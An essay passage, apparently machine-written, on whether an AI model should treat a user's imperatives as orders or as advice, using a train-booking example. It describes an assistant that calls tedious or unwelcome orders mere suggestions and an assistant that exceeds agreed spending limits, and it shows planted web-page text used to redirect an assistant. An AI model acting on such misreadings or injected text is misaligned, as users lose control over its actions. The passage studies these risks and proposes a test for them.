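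If the assistant asks, it interrupts the user, fares may rise while she is away from her phone, and she may stop reading its questions. The rule also assumes that her answer will settle the matter. If the train is the better choice anyway, the assistant can book it, because that satisfies both interpretations.

The answer also depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the flight is non-refundable and the user has a good reason for not flying, so that ignoring a real order would cost 200 instead of 50. If the probability that the imperative is an order is 0.2, treating it as optional now costs 40 on average, and treating it as binding still costs 16. The assistant should therefore book the train, even though the user probably only meant to permit it. The same reasoning supports treating a spending limit as binding even when the user mentions it casually.

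The assistant should first establish whether an imperative comes from someone entitled to instruct it and, only if it does, estimate how likely it is to be an order. Otherwise, someone could misuse the assistant by hiding an instruction in a web page and making it sound urgent or the consequences of ignoring it seem severe.

### Calling an order advice

An assistant that may treat some imperatives as advice can also excuse itself from real orders. Under the rule, it treats an imperative as optional if the probability that it is an order is 0.2, but one in five such imperatives is an order. That may be acceptable if the estimate is honest. But an assistant could arrive at a low estimate because the task is tedious or because it already prefers another plan. Hobbes complained about readers who similarly choose whichever interpretation suits their argument.

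OpenAI has several rules that make this harder. An assistant may politely object to an instruction that seems against the user's interests, but it has to respect her final decision. If it thinks the train is a bad idea, it should say so instead of deciding that she can't have meant the instruction as an order. It also has to stay within the limits it has agreed with her, even when exceeding them seems to be in her interest.

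Text with less authority also must not change how the assistant interprets an instruction with more authority. A hotel might state on its website that budgets are only a starting point and that most guests are glad they paid for a better room. The assistant shouldn't take this as evidence that the user's £400 budget was only a suggestion.

I also think prohibitions, spending limits and instructions to stop should bind the assistant unless the user clearly makes them optional, because a wrong guess about them can be expensive or impossible to undo. The assistant should also tell the user whenever it treats a plain imperative as optional, ideally while she can still change the result. For example, it could hold the flight without paying and write, "I took 'Take the train' as a suggestion and found a quicker flight. Shall I book the train instead?"

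Researchers could test whether a model excuses itself in this way by changing only how much work an imperative involves. They could tell the model "Check the cancellation policy of every hotel on the list" and give it a list of either three hotels or three hundred. If the model is more likely to call the sentence a suggestion when the list is long, the effort may be influencing its interpretation. People might also take the sentence less strictly with three hundred hotels, so the researchers should run the same test on people and compare how much the model's and people's interpretations change.
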